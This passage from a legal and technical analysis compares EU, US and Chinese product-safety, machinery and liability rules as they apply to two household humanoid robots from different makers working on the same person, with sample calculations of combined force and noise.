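ISO is also developing ISO 25874, a type-B standard for safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. It distinguishes service robots from industrial ones on the grounds that they may work with people of any age or ability and aren't limited to industrial sites. The project was at an early stage in 2026. Its comment period opened on 21 April, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue, and has since closed, according to ISO's entry.

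Despite its name, this standard is unlikely to give ISO a single place for rules on several robots that apply everywhere. Its scope excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218, service robots covered by ISO 13482, commercial floor cleaners, and the lifting or transport of people. That leaves mainly robots that fall between the existing standards. The published summary doesn't mention several robots, and even if the committee added a clause on them, it wouldn't apply to two household humanoids covered by ISO 13482.

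## Two household robots under European Union law

ISO 13482 is voluntary, but European Union law binds anyone who sells a household robot in the EU. Suppose a resident of Lyon buys humanoid A in mid-December 2026 and humanoid B, from another maker, in March 2027, each soon after it first reaches the EU market. Both do housework and help the resident out of bed. Machinery law and general product safety law impose duties on the makers before the sale. Product liability law determines who pays if someone gets hurt.

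### Machinery law changes between the two purchases

Robot A falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which each member state had to write into national law. Robot B falls under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. Shops can keep selling machines that reached the market lawfully under the directive, so homes will contain both kinds of robot for years.

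Lawmakers have not moved the Machinery Regulation's start date since a correction in July 2023, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Their latest amendment, from July 2026, addresses the overlap with the EU's AI Act by largely exempting machinery from that act's direct application. In return, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

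Both machinery laws exclude household appliances for domestic use, which come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024) describes these appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and gives vacuum cleaners as an example. A robot vacuum is therefore outside both laws.

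A humanoid is harder to classify. If it only mopped floors and loaded the dishwasher, its maker could argue that it was a household appliance. Robots A and B also help a person out of bed, which goes beyond housekeeping, so they are probably machinery. AiMOGA had its humanoid Mornine certified for machinery safety, so at least one maker seems to take the same view.

### What the CE mark on a humanoid means

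Before selling robot B, its maker has to assess the risks, design the robot to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation, and compile technical documentation. The maker then carries out the conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. By signing, it takes responsibility for the robot's compliance. No public authority approves the robot before it is sold, but authorities can ask for the documents for at least ten years afterwards.

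The maker has to prevent contact with moving parts that could lead to accidents, and its measures have to suit both people who merely share a space with the robot and people who interact with it. Annex III doesn't set a force limit for such contact.

Annex I lists the higher-risk machines whose assessment may have to involve an outside body. Makers of machines in Part B, which includes chainsaws and circular saws, can assess them without an outside body if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. For anything in Part A, the maker must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has registered for this work.

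Neither part lists household robots by name, but Part A includes machinery in which a "self-evolving" machine learning system performs a safety function. If robot B uses a learned vision system to stop its arm near people, and that system keeps learning in the home, a notified body has to assess the system, though not the rest of the robot. It is less clear whether a system that stops learning at the factory counts. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the experts writing the Commission's guide to the new Regulation had not fully agreed on their text about AI safety functions by October 2026. When a notified body takes part, its identification number follows the CE mark, so the resident can look for it there.

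The presumption of conformity that comes with ISO 10218 doesn't extend to household robots. According to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, from the construction equipment association CECE, the Commission wants to carry over to the Regulation most of the standards listed under the directive. But if a standard doesn't cover a second robot, following it gives the maker no presumption of conformity on that point.

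Each robot in the flat has its own CE mark and declaration of conformity, but neither maker has declared anything about the two robots together.

### When two machines count as one

The Regulation, like ISO 12100, treats an assembly of machinery as a single machine if its members "function as an integral whole". The European Union (2019) text of the directive uses the same wording, so whether the two robots count as one machine doesn't depend on which law applies.

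The Commission had published four chapters of its new guide by November 2026, none of them on assemblies. Its guide to the directive is therefore still the best official explanation, although it isn't legally binding. According to that guide, a group of machines is an assembly only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The machines carry out a common function, such as making a particular product.
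- The operation of each machine directly affects the others or the whole, so that the whole needs a risk assessment.
- The machines have a common control system.

A packaging machine and a labelling machine that work together can form an assembly, but connected machines that work independently of each other do not. The table applies these conditions to four ways of using robots A and B.

| Arrangement | Common function | Direct effect on each other | Common control | Assembly? |
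|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own app | No | No | No | No |
| One AI system gives them separate chores | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| One AI system has A wash the dishes and B dry them | Yes | Slight | Yes | Arguable |
| One AI system has both lift the resident together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Sharing an app or an AI system is therefore not enough to make two robots an assembly. The Commission similarly says that a plant with several production lines isn't an assembly merely because one production control system runs them all. An app that sends A to the laundry and B to the kitchen resembles that control system.

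The dishes are harder to classify. Drying follows washing much as labelling follows packaging, but the Commission also allows a production line to be treated as several separate machines if there is no safety-related connection between them. If B only waits when A stops, there may be no such connection.

Lifting the resident together creates an obvious hazard if one robot fails. A 70 kg person weighs about 690 N, so each robot carries roughly 345 N if they share the load equally. If robot A loses power and lets go, robot B suddenly has to carry all 690 N, or the resident falls. A proper assessment of this lift therefore has to cover both robots.

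The same AI system might direct all of these activities in one morning. The robots could then count as an assembly while they lift the resident, and as two separate machines an hour later. The definition sets no minimum duration, and the guide's examples are mostly machines that stay in place once installed. Authorities would have to decide whether brief cooperation that exists only in software is enough to make them an assembly.

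The Commission's nearest household example is motorised furniture, such as several kitchen cupboards with powered doors in separate units. The Commission doesn't consider these cupboards an assembly unless they fully meet the usual conditions. The same applies to two humanoids that share only a room.

If the robots do form an assembly, the law comes close to requiring an assessment of combined force. The Regulation requires the risk assessment to cover risks from interactions between the machines. For machines designed to work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. The manufacturer of the assembly would have to consider what happens when both robots hold the resident and one of them stops. There is still no numerical limit for the combined force, and unless Annex I applies, the manufacturer can assess the assembly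 without an outside body.

### Two separate machines in one room

Even if the two robots do not form an assembly, each maker's duties can require it to consider the other's robot. A machine has to meet the requirements of Annex III under conditions that its maker can reasonably foresee, and the maker has to identify hazardous situations as well as hazards. A resident caught between two humanoids is in a hazardous situation, and as more people own such robots, makers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen it.

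The Regulation mentions interactions between machines only for assemblies. The sentence on assemblies adds a duty for whoever combines machines, and nothing in it lets the maker of a single machine ignore what else is likely to be in the room. A maker could argue that lawmakers left the other cases out, but this isn't very convincing.

Annex III also requires a maker to design its machine so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The rule appears under the heading "Protection against corruption", and the Commission's new chapter on it deals with cybersecurity, but the wording isn't limited to attacks. If robot B accepts commands from another company's AI system, its maker should at least ensure that no command can switch off the robot's own force limits. This safeguard would not limit the robots' combined force if the system commanded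 each one to push within its own limit.

### Who would sign for the pair

Under the Commission's interpretation, whoever puts an assembly together is its manufacturer, whether that is the maker of one of the machines, a contractor or the user. The manufacturer has to assess the assembly as a whole, compile a technical file, attach a separate marking plate with a CE mark and sign a declaration.

If the resident connects A and B to an AI system that has them lift the resident out of bed together, the resident may be the manufacturer under the Regulation, because its definition includes someone who manufactures machinery and puts it into service for their own use. Taken literally, this would require the resident to write a technical file before the first lift.

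The exemption for private users doesn't clearly apply. Under it, a non-professional user who makes a "substantial modification" to their own machine, for their own use, doesn't become its manufacturer. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain kinds of added protection. Linking two robots through software might qualify as a modification of each, but creating a new assembly is a different act, which the exemption doesn't explicitly cover. Protecting a resident who alters one robot but not one who connects two would make little sense, so an authority might well extend the exemption, which would leave the assembly without a manufacturer.

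The company that developed the AI system is a more sensible candidate for the manufacturer, since it designed the joint movement. But it sells software, not the two robots, and the Regulation defines a manufacturer as someone who makes machinery or markets it under their own name. The case for treating the company as the manufacturer would be stronger if it advertised its software for making two robots lift things together. None of the sources examined here settles the question.

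A shop would also count as the manufacturer if it sold A and B under its own brand as a matched pair with a common controller. Normally, a shop has to check that each robot has its CE mark, declaration and instructions, but not whether two robots are safe together.

Under the directive, the Commission did not regard separately sold software as a safety component. Under the Regulation, from January 2027, such software can count as one if it performs a safety function, and its maker then has to assess it and give it a CE mark. For example, the AI company might sell a program that reads both robots' force sensors and keeps their combined push on a person below 50 N. If the program uses self-evolving machine learning, a notified body has to assess it.

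Of the Regulation's rules, this one comes closest to outside certification of the combined force of two separately sold robots, but it applies only if somebody chooses to sell such a program. A company whose AI system directs both robots without claiming to keep anyone safe would not be selling a safety component, so it could avoid this assessment by offering less protection.

Machinery law already has a way for a maker to assess its product together with another company's machine, which it applies to interchangeable equipment. This is a device that the operator attaches to a machine to change its function, such as a plough on a tractor. The equipment's maker must ensure that the combination meets the safety requirements and specify suitable machines by model or technical characteristics. Two humanoids working side by side don't fit this definition because neither is attached to the other,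 but the rule shows that a maker can assess a combination without knowing exactly which machine the customer owns. The maker of B could, for instance, approve joint lifting only with robots that are below a certain weight and release a person on a shared command.

The Regulation also lets member states set rules to protect people who use machinery, as long as the rules don't require changes to the machines. A government could, for example, forbid two humanoids from lifting a person unless a carer is present. None of the sources examined here mentions such a rule for homes.

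### Products that people use together

General product safety law is more explicit about other products. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the GPSR, allows businesses to sell consumers only safe products. It has applied since 13 December 2024, according to European Union guidelines for businesses. A safe product presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The GPSR also covers products that consumers receive as part of a service, so it could apply to a rented humanoid.

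Article 6 lists what to consider when judging a product's safety. If people are likely to use the product with other products, the assessment must include its effect on those products and their effect on it. This includes the effect of separate items that "determine, change or complete" how the product works, and an AI system directing robot B from outside fits that description. The list also includes the risk to children, older people and people with disabilities, and any ability of the product to learn.

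Some accidents with two robots fit well under Article 6, which is about the effects of products on each other. If robot A bumps robot B's elbow and B's hand then hits the resident, A has affected B. But in the earlier example of two 40 N pushes on one person, neither robot affects the other, since both work as their makers intended.

If it is foreseeable that a second humanoid will help with the same person, an assessor can consider the combined force under the definition of a safe product, which covers foreseeable conditions of use. The list in Article 6 is also open. It may therefore be unnecessary to argue that A affects B by making B's push more dangerous, an argument that stretches the wording.

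The harder problem is that Article 6 may not apply to robots A and B at all. For products that have their own harmonised EU law, such as machinery, the GPSR's safety requirements don't apply to "risks or categories of risks" that the other law covers. Machinery law covers harmful contact with moving parts, which arguably includes being squeezed by two robots. If so, Article 6 doesn't apply to that risk.

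On the opposite reading, machinery law covers interactions between machines only in assemblies, so the GPSR fills the gap when two robots are not an assembly. The Commission's original proposal supports the general idea, since the general safety requirement was meant to complement harmonised law, according to the recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346*. The first reading seems somewhat stronger because the exclusion extends to whole categories of risk.

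The choice between the readings may matter less than it appears, because each maker separately has a duty under both. If machinery law covers the risk, the maker has to deal with it as a foreseeable condition, and if the GPSR covers it, the maker must not sell a robot that is unsafe in that condition. The GPSR's requirement for an internal risk analysis doesn't apply to machinery even where machinery law leaves a gap, so the maker would have to include the second robot in its machinery assessment either way.

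The GPSR lets authorities act if experience shows that a product is dangerous, even when it meets the relevant standards. It doesn't provide a certificate for the pair of robots or set a limit on their combined force.

### Paying for an injury that two robots caused

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability makes businesses pay for harm from defective products even if no one proves they were at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market after that date, so it applies to both A and B. If A had reached the market two weeks earlier, the product liability directive of 1985 would govern it.

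A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, the relevant circumstances include the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including by connecting them. This is narrower than Article 6 of the GPSR, which also covers the product's effect on the others. But a court must consider all circumstances, so it can take a combined push into account even if neither robot changed how the other worked.

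Suppose the two 40 N pushes make the resident fall and break a hip, causing €60,000 in losses. Each maker can point out that its robot's push alone would not have knocked the resident over. The resident can reply that a robot for the home should detect when a person starts to lose their balance, whatever else is pushing them. A court would have to decide separately for each robot whether it was defective.

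If both robots were defective and both helped cause the fall, the makers are jointly and severally liable. The resident can claim the full €60,000 from either maker, but not twice. The maker that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal already left this contribution to national rules, and the final directive does the same. If a French court divided the responsibility equally, each maker would ultimately pay €30,000. If the maker of A had gone bankrupt, the maker of B would have to pay the full €60,000.

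If only A was defective, its maker owes the full €60,000, even if somebody else's conduct also contributed to the harm, for instance if B was a rented robot and its remote operator steered it carelessly. If neither robot was defective, the resident gets nothing under the directive and would need another basis for a claim, such as negligence. Joint liability therefore helps only once the court has found that both makers should have done more, and it doesn't solve the problem of two robots that are each safe alone.

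The company that makes the AI system can also be liable, because the directive treats software as a product. If a robot maker builds another company's component into its robot, or connects the component under its own control, both companies can be liable for a defect the component caused. If the resident chose the AI system independently, the robot makers can argue that the connection was outside their control. That argument would be weaker if they had advertised their robots as compatible with the system.

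The resident normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. With two robots, this may mean working out which one moved first and how hard each pushed. The Machinery Regulation requires some self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. The resident would have to ask a court to order the makers to disclose such data, which the directive allows. The directive also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases that are too technically complex for the claimant to prove.

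### Compensation is no substitute for an assessment

An assessment before sale starts with one product, but a court starts with an injured person and asks what happened, so it considers both robots from the beginning. Liability law is therefore better suited in one respect to dealing with the robots' combined force, but it applies only after an injury, such as the resident's broken hip.

The prospect of paying could still make robots safer. A maker that might have to cover the whole loss has a reason to test its robot with other robots, and its insurer may require those tests. But a judgment about one fall in Lyon would not give other makers a force limit, and a maker could decide that rare claims cost less than the tests.

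Some of the dangers may never lead to compensation. If A and B each hold one of the resident's wrists for ten minutes without causing injury, the resident may have no damage to claim for under the directive. Machinery law can deal with this earlier, since Annex III requires makers to address psychological stress from interacting with a machine as well as dangerous contact. But each maker would assess only the stress of being held by one robot.

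## Two household robots under United States and Chinese rules

If humanoids A and B stood in a flat in Chicago instead of Lyon, neither would need a CE mark. The US communications regulator has to authorise a humanoid's radio, but no federal agency has to approve how its arms move before a shop can sell it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees the safety of household products, mostly acts after they are sold. China is moving towards binding safety standards for humanoids, but most are still only planned.

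### What the CPSC can do about a robot

The CPSC can set binding rules for a type of product, and makers must then certify that their products comply. The agency oversees about 15,000 product categories, according to Scripps News' *Consumer Reports sounds alarm over federal product safety watchdog*. Gabe Knight, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, told the broadcaster that countless categories have no specific safety regulations, including some linked to deaths. A product liability litigator argues in Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* that regulators wrote the existing US rules with robot vacuums and robot arms in mind, and that no coherent framework governs home humanoids.

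The Consumer Product Safety Act also requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if the standard would adequately reduce a risk and most makers are likely to follow it. This saves years of work when the standard covers the hazard. If no standard covers the combined force of two robots, the CPSC would have to write a rule and show that the rule was reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. That would be difficult while hardly any homes have two humanoids.

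Companies have to report dangers much sooner. A maker, distributor or shop must tell the CPSC at once, normally within 24 hours, if it learns something that reasonably suggests that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the Chicago resident falls after A and B each push with 40 N, each maker may check its own robot's data, find a push well within the design limit and see nothing to report. A shop that sold both robots and took the resident's complaint might know more than either maker.

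The CPSC's explanation of what counts as a defect includes the example of a kite made of electrically conductive material. If the kite gets caught in a power line and hangs within reach of the ground, it can electrocute someone. The CPSC considers this a design defect, even though the kite's maker doesn't supply the power line. By the same reasoning, a humanoid could be defective because of what happens when it meets another company's humanoid. A maker would object that power lines are much more common than second humanoids. That objection is fair in 2026 but will weaken as more humanoids are sold.

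If the CPSC finds a substantial hazard, it can order a company, after a hearing, to repair or replace the product or refund the price. Most recalls are voluntary agreements with the company. For a humanoid, the repair could be a software update that makes the robot let go of a person when another robot comes close. The agency would still have to decide whether to recall A, B or both.

The same law also requires a manufacturer to report when at least three lawsuits about one "particular model" over deaths or grievous injuries end in a settlement or a judgment for the injured side within a set two-year period. Three accidents in which A was one of the two robots could reach that number, but three accidents involving six different models would not, even if they all happened in the same way.

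### An agency with a quorum again

Before September 2026, the CPSC could not have adopted a rule on humanoids because it had too few commissioners. Karen Sessions took office in August and Brien Lorenze on 8 September, restoring the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) that the commission can again advance rules, vote on enforcement and issue guidance. On 10 November, the president nominated Peter Feldman, acting chairman since January 2025, as chairman, subject to Senate confirmation.

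The CPSC has fewer people to do this work. Consumer Reports counted 546 full-time employees in 2024 and estimates 459 for 2026, a fall of about 16%. Former staff in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* fear that the agency is weaker than ever. A CPSC spokesperson told Scripps News that critics were measuring the wrong things and pointed to a record number of recalls and to dangerous goods stopped at ports. Recalls are a reasonable measure for chargers that catch fire, but they are less informative about a hazard that appears only when two products are used on the same person, because someone first has to notice that both products were involved.

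### What UL 3300 covers

The American standard that comes closest to covering a household humanoid is UL 3300, for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. UL Standards & Engagement writes the standard, and a separate company, UL Solutions, tests robots against it. UL (2020) first issued UL 3300 in August 2020 as an outline of investigation, a set of requirements for judging a new kind of product. GlobalSpec's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) dates the full standard to 14 May 2024.

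UL 3300 covers the "robotic function" of a product, according to the catalogue entry for ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025). If the product has another function with its own safety standard, that standard applies as well. UL 3300 also covers commercial robots that can keep working without a trained person stepping in.

According to ANSI, the standard excludes robots meant to treat, steady or move people, whether at home or in a hospital or care facility. Robots A and B both help the resident out of bed, so both are outside the standard. A robot meant to steady someone by the shoulder, as in the example at the start, could be outside it too. Because the exclusion depends on what the maker intends the robot to do, a humanoid sold only for housework would be covered, even though it might end up steadying a resident who grabs its arm.

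A humanoid sold for lifting people could also fall under the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices. Medical devices are not consumer products under the CPSC's law, so different federal agencies could regulate two identical humanoids if one maker advertised lifting patients and the other advertised doing laundry.

UL 3300 does not cover robot vacuums either, because they have their own American standard, UL 1017. The humanoid that trips over a vacuum therefore involves two standards, as it did under ISO 13482.

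### Contact, speed and being trapped

UL Standards & Engagement's *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* describes the standard's main requirements. The standard divides robots into classes by height and mass, and each class has its own speed limits and rules for detecting and avoiding objects. Classifying by mass makes sense for collisions, since a heavier robot hits harder at the same speed. But each robot is classified separately, so two 30 kg robots that bump into a resident together both stay in the 30 kg class, even though 60 kg is moving towards the resident.

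Robot arms that can grasp or slide things must not entrap a person. This rule could prohibit a gripper that closes around a wrist too loosely to fail a force test.

Two robots can trap someone between them without using their arms. If A stands at one end of a narrow kitchen and B stops at the other, the resident between them can't get out. UL Standards & Engagement mentions entrapment only in connection with a robot's manipulators. Whether an assessor would count this as entrapment depends on how the full clause defines the term.

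Robots under UL 3300 also need lights and sounds that show people where the robot is and where it is going, particularly for "vulnerable persons". UL Standards & Engagement's *Accounting for the Safety of People with Disabilities in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) explains that these are people at greater risk of harm, and that considerations for them appear throughout the standard. A robot has to respond appropriately if such a person does something unexpected. With two robots in the room, the signals may compete, and a resident with poor sight who hears two different warning tones has to work out which robot is about to move and in which direction.

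The published scope and summaries don't mention several robots in one space. UL Standards & Engagement applies the requirements to "each" robot, which suggests that each product is assessed on its own. The detailed clauses could still require a test with a second robot nearby, for example under foreseeable misuse, which the standard covers.

### The first robot certified to UL 3300

UL Solutions (2026) announced its first certification for a robot in public places in March. It went to Tally, Simbe's robot that drives along supermarket aisles and scans the shelves. The certification covers the robot and its charging dock, so one assessment can cover two pieces of equipment that one maker sells to work together.

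Tally, a robot that scans shelves, passed more than 40 tests, according to Simbe (2026). These included tests of the battery, the reliability of the control system, stability on common shop floors and stopping for people. Because Tally has little reason to touch anyone on purpose, its certificate is weak evidence of how UL would judge a humanoid that helps a resident put on a coat.

By the time of these announcements, OSHA had added UL 3300 to the standards that its recognised testing laboratories can use. Employers can use a UL 3300 certificate from one of these laboratories to help show that equipment meets workplace rules. This doesn't help a resident who buys a humanoid for a private flat, but a shop with several Tallys could use the same certificate for all of them.

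### Humanoids that Americans can take home

1X sells NEO outright and also offers it by subscription for $499 a month. The Chinese company Unitree began shipping its R1, which Mondaq describes as an entry-level home robot, at $4,900. That is less than a year of the NEO subscription, so a household with one humanoid could add a second from another maker without doubling its spending. The American company Figure put its Figure 03 into homes for early tests in late 2025.

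Figure 03 has foam padding on its limbs and sensors in its hands that can detect a force of three grams, about 0.03 N. Both features could make contact gentler, but neither limits how hard the robot can push. A sensitive hand can still press firmly if the software lets it. The sensors also measure only the robot's own contact, not a second robot's push.

Certificates for humanoids often concern hazards other than contact with people. When Figure introduced the robot in October 2025, it said the battery had passed UN 38.3, a series of tests that show whether a lithium battery is safe to transport. Of AiMOGA Robotics' European certificates for Mornine, only the one for machinery safety has much to do with a robot touching a person, and a buyer would need the test report to know which kinds of contact it covered. A battery certificate is valuable in a home, but a shop assistant who calls the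 robot "certified" because of it would mislead the buyer about the robot's other hazards.

NEO has an unusual safeguard, a remote human operator. The robot does about 60–70% of its work by itself, and the operator helps with the rest using a virtual reality headset, according to Mondaq. The operator can see into the home and might notice a second humanoid reaching for the resident. But the operator isn't always connected, and a camera on NEO's head may not show what happens behind the resident's back. If the second robot is a rented cleaner with its own remote supervisor, the operator and supervisor work for different companies and may have no way to talk to each other.

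In February 2025, Figure also demonstrated two humanoids putting away groceries in a kitchen, with one handing items to the other. Both ran the same neural network. The demonstration shows that two humanoids can share a household task, so a maker can't easily dismiss the idea as far-fetched. A safety assessor can't learn much about A and B from it, because A and B come from different makers and the robots in the demonstration were handling groceries, which don't move on their own.

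### Suing after an accident in the United States

US law gives an injured resident three main ways to sue over a product. The resident can argue that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that the maker built this particular robot badly, or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The litigator in Mondaq thinks none of these fits home robots neatly. If the robot keeps learning after the sale, it is hard to identify the allegedly dangerous design.

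Failure to warn may be the easiest of the three to use. Mondaq's examples of what buyers should know include a robot's trouble telling a child from an adult and when it might topple or grip too hard. A warning to keep other robots away while it is lifting would fit the same list.

That warning might protect the maker in court, but it protects the resident only if they remember it. The maker could also program the robot to follow the same instruction, so that it does not start a lift while it detects another humanoid within reach.

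### China's first humanoid standards

In China, companies must get CCC certification before selling any type of product on a government list. Robot makers can also apply for the China Robot mark, which is voluntary and has existed since 2016. Both schemes certify products, so A and B would each need their own certificate. Separately, China bans making, importing or selling products that fail a mandatory national standard, but recommended standards are voluntary.

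In February 2026, a committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a plan for standards across humanoid robotics and embodied AI. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists six parts, which run from common terms and computing to complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. In August, the ministry circulated a draft guide that called for at least 100 key standards by 2028, Xinhua reported. Both documents are frameworks for future standards, so a maker can't test a robot against them.

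The Chinese government approved the first six national standards for humanoids in October, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers simulated testing, according to HEA.CN's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Most of the published figures concern whether a humanoid can do useful work. A robot should succeed in at least 90% of its attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and in at least 85% with things that bend or break easily. A humanoid could therefore drop or crush about one fragile object in seven and still pass, a failure rate that may be acceptable for household objects but is too high for handling people.

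Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives 0.5 m/s as the recommended top speed for a robot approaching a person, about half an adult's strolling pace. The newspaper also calls this limit a red line, which sounds stricter than a recommendation.

The earlier collision model helps to show what this speed means. For a 60 kg robot and a torso with an effective mass of 40 kg, a bump at 0.5 m/s produces

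F = 0.5 × √(24 × 25,000) ≈ 390 N

This is above the 280 N limit for a brief bump to the chest. If a second robot behind the resident stops them from recoiling, the same calculation gives about 610 N. Padding would reduce both figures, and Malm and colleagues' more lenient model allowed 0.7 m/s for a heavier robot. Still, a walking speed limit can't replace a contact limit, and it offers less protection when another robot blocks the resident's recoil.

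The standards also recommend that a humanoid built for heavy work be able to move at least 15 kg. Holding up 15 kg takes about 147 N, slightly more than the 140 N limit for steady pressure on the chest. A robot that meets this recommendation is therefore strong enough to exceed the limit, so its software has to restrict its force. When there are two such robots, each robot's software restricts only the force of its own arms.

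The motion control standard requires the robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which led the drafting of that part, told Beijing Daily that humanoids can barely move below this rate. A robot could meet this requirement without detecting that someone else's robot is leaning on the resident.

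### Standards that let robots communicate

Xinhua reported that in June MIIT proposed several industry standards for humanoids, including one on the "general technical requirements" of interconnected systems. E Lei says common interfaces are a basic purpose of the first national standards and compares them to screw holes that fit any car. For E Lei, the benefit is lower costs for companies that make parts.

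A common interface could make a safety rule practical. In the example of two 40 N pushes, each robot would have to send the other its contact force in a format the other can read. A future standard could require humanoids to send this force, and to reduce it when the total gets too high. The interface alone is not a safety rule, just as the fleet software in the warehouse was not a safety function, because two robots may use it only to divide chores.

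The number of products is a good reason to prefer this to testing pairs. Chinese manufacturers released more than 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to Xinhua. With 330 models, the number of possible pairs of different models is

330 × 329 / 2 = 54,285

No laboratory will test every pair of models, and each new model would add at least 330 more pairs. A requirement that each robot can meet alone, such as sending its contact force in a common format, needs only one test per model.

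These numbers will matter sooner in China than elsewhere. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026) cites a ministry official who said in October that the country made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year. Most of these won't go to homes, but some makers are selling directly to households. UBTech had more than 13,361 advance orders for its U1 companion robots by July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). It markets two of the models, priced at 119,800 and 169,800 yuan, to households and individuals. The battery lasts two to four hours, so a family that wanted company for a parent all day might need a second robot to take over while the first charges.

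### Nine mandatory standards at the proposal stage

On 2 December 2026, the ministry proposed drafting nine mandatory standards for humanoids. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), asks for comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start these projects. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準* (2026) stresses that no finished standard exists yet. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives 18 months for the drafting, which would take it to the middle of 2028. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, three large Chinese robot makers, are taking part.

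Most press coverage is about the ethics standard, but combined force fits more naturally in the mechanical safety standard. The other seven cover electrical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and whole-machine management (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). The available reports give no force limits for the mechanical standard and don't mention a second robot. Drafting has hardly begun, so the committee could still add a test with two robots. That would be much easier now than after makers have designed their products around a mandatory standard.

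The ethics proposal would require a robot to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, Xinhua reported. The robot would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode.

It isn't clear from the reports whether helping someone out of bed counts as intimate contact. If it does, A and B would presumably each ask for permission. The resident might agree to A's arm around the shoulders and, a minute later, to B's hand on the back, without being asked whether they want both at once. If the resident then tells A to stop, B still has permission and may keep holding on. A better rule would have each robot ask again when another joins in, and would treat a refusal to one as a reason for both to let go.

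A strict confirmation rule could also cause harm in emergencies. A falling resident has no time to approve two requests, so the drafters will probably need an exception for catching someone. But that exception would apply when two robots are most likely to grab the same person, because both would detect the fall and act without waiting.

The off switch for emotional mode raises a less dangerous version of the old span-of-control problem. If A and B both try to comfort an upset resident, pressing the switch on A would leave B talking. The reports describe the switch as a feature of each robot and don't specify whether one switch could turn off the mode on several robots.

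Other parts of the plan could help investigators after an accident. Stan explains that each humanoid would have a unique identifier that nobody can alter, so that an ethics incident can be traced to whoever is responsible. Data recorded under the separate data-recording standard might show when each robot touched the resident and how hard it pushed. The ethics standard would also require robots to delete stored data within set time limits, so the drafters will have to make sure that a robot doesn't erase the record of a fall before anyone asks for it.

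Records from two makers also need synchronized timestamps. At 0.5 m/s, a robot travels 25 cm in half a second. If A's clock is half a second behind B's, the combined record could show A reaching the resident first even though B had already knocked them over.

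## Noise and radio rules that add up several sources

The rules for household robots mostly cover one product at a time. European noise law and American radio law also limit a person's total exposure to noise or radio waves from all the machines around them, whoever made the machines, and include a method for adding up the sources. Lawmakers who wanted to limit the combined force of two household robots could try to copy this approach.

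### Two machines at 84 decibels

EU product law requires a machine's maker to declare how much noise the machine emits. Separately, the European Union's *Directive 2003/10/EC* (2003) limits the noise a worker may receive over a working day. This daily exposure "covers all noises present at work", not just the noise of the one machine that the maker's figure describes.

Noise levels are in decibels, written dB(A) when the meter weights sounds roughly as human hearing does. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, so it would be wrong to add the levels of two machines directly. The correct method is to convert each level to energy, add the energies and convert back:

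L = 10 × log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

Suppose two machines each produce 84 dB(A) where a worker stands. Doubling the sound energy adds 3 decibels, so the total is about 87 dB(A). A worker exposed to that level for an eight-hour day without hearing protection reaches the directive's exposure limit. If both machines run for only four hours and the rest of the day is quiet, the worker receives half the energy and the daily exposure is 84 dB(A).

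The directive also has two lower thresholds. Above 80 dB(A), the employer must make hearing protectors available. From 85 dB(A), workers must wear them, and above that level the employer must have a programme to reduce the noise. With one machine at 84 dB(A), the employer only has to offer earmuffs. If a second machine raises the combined level above 85 dB(A), workers must wear the earmuffs and the employer must start the programme.

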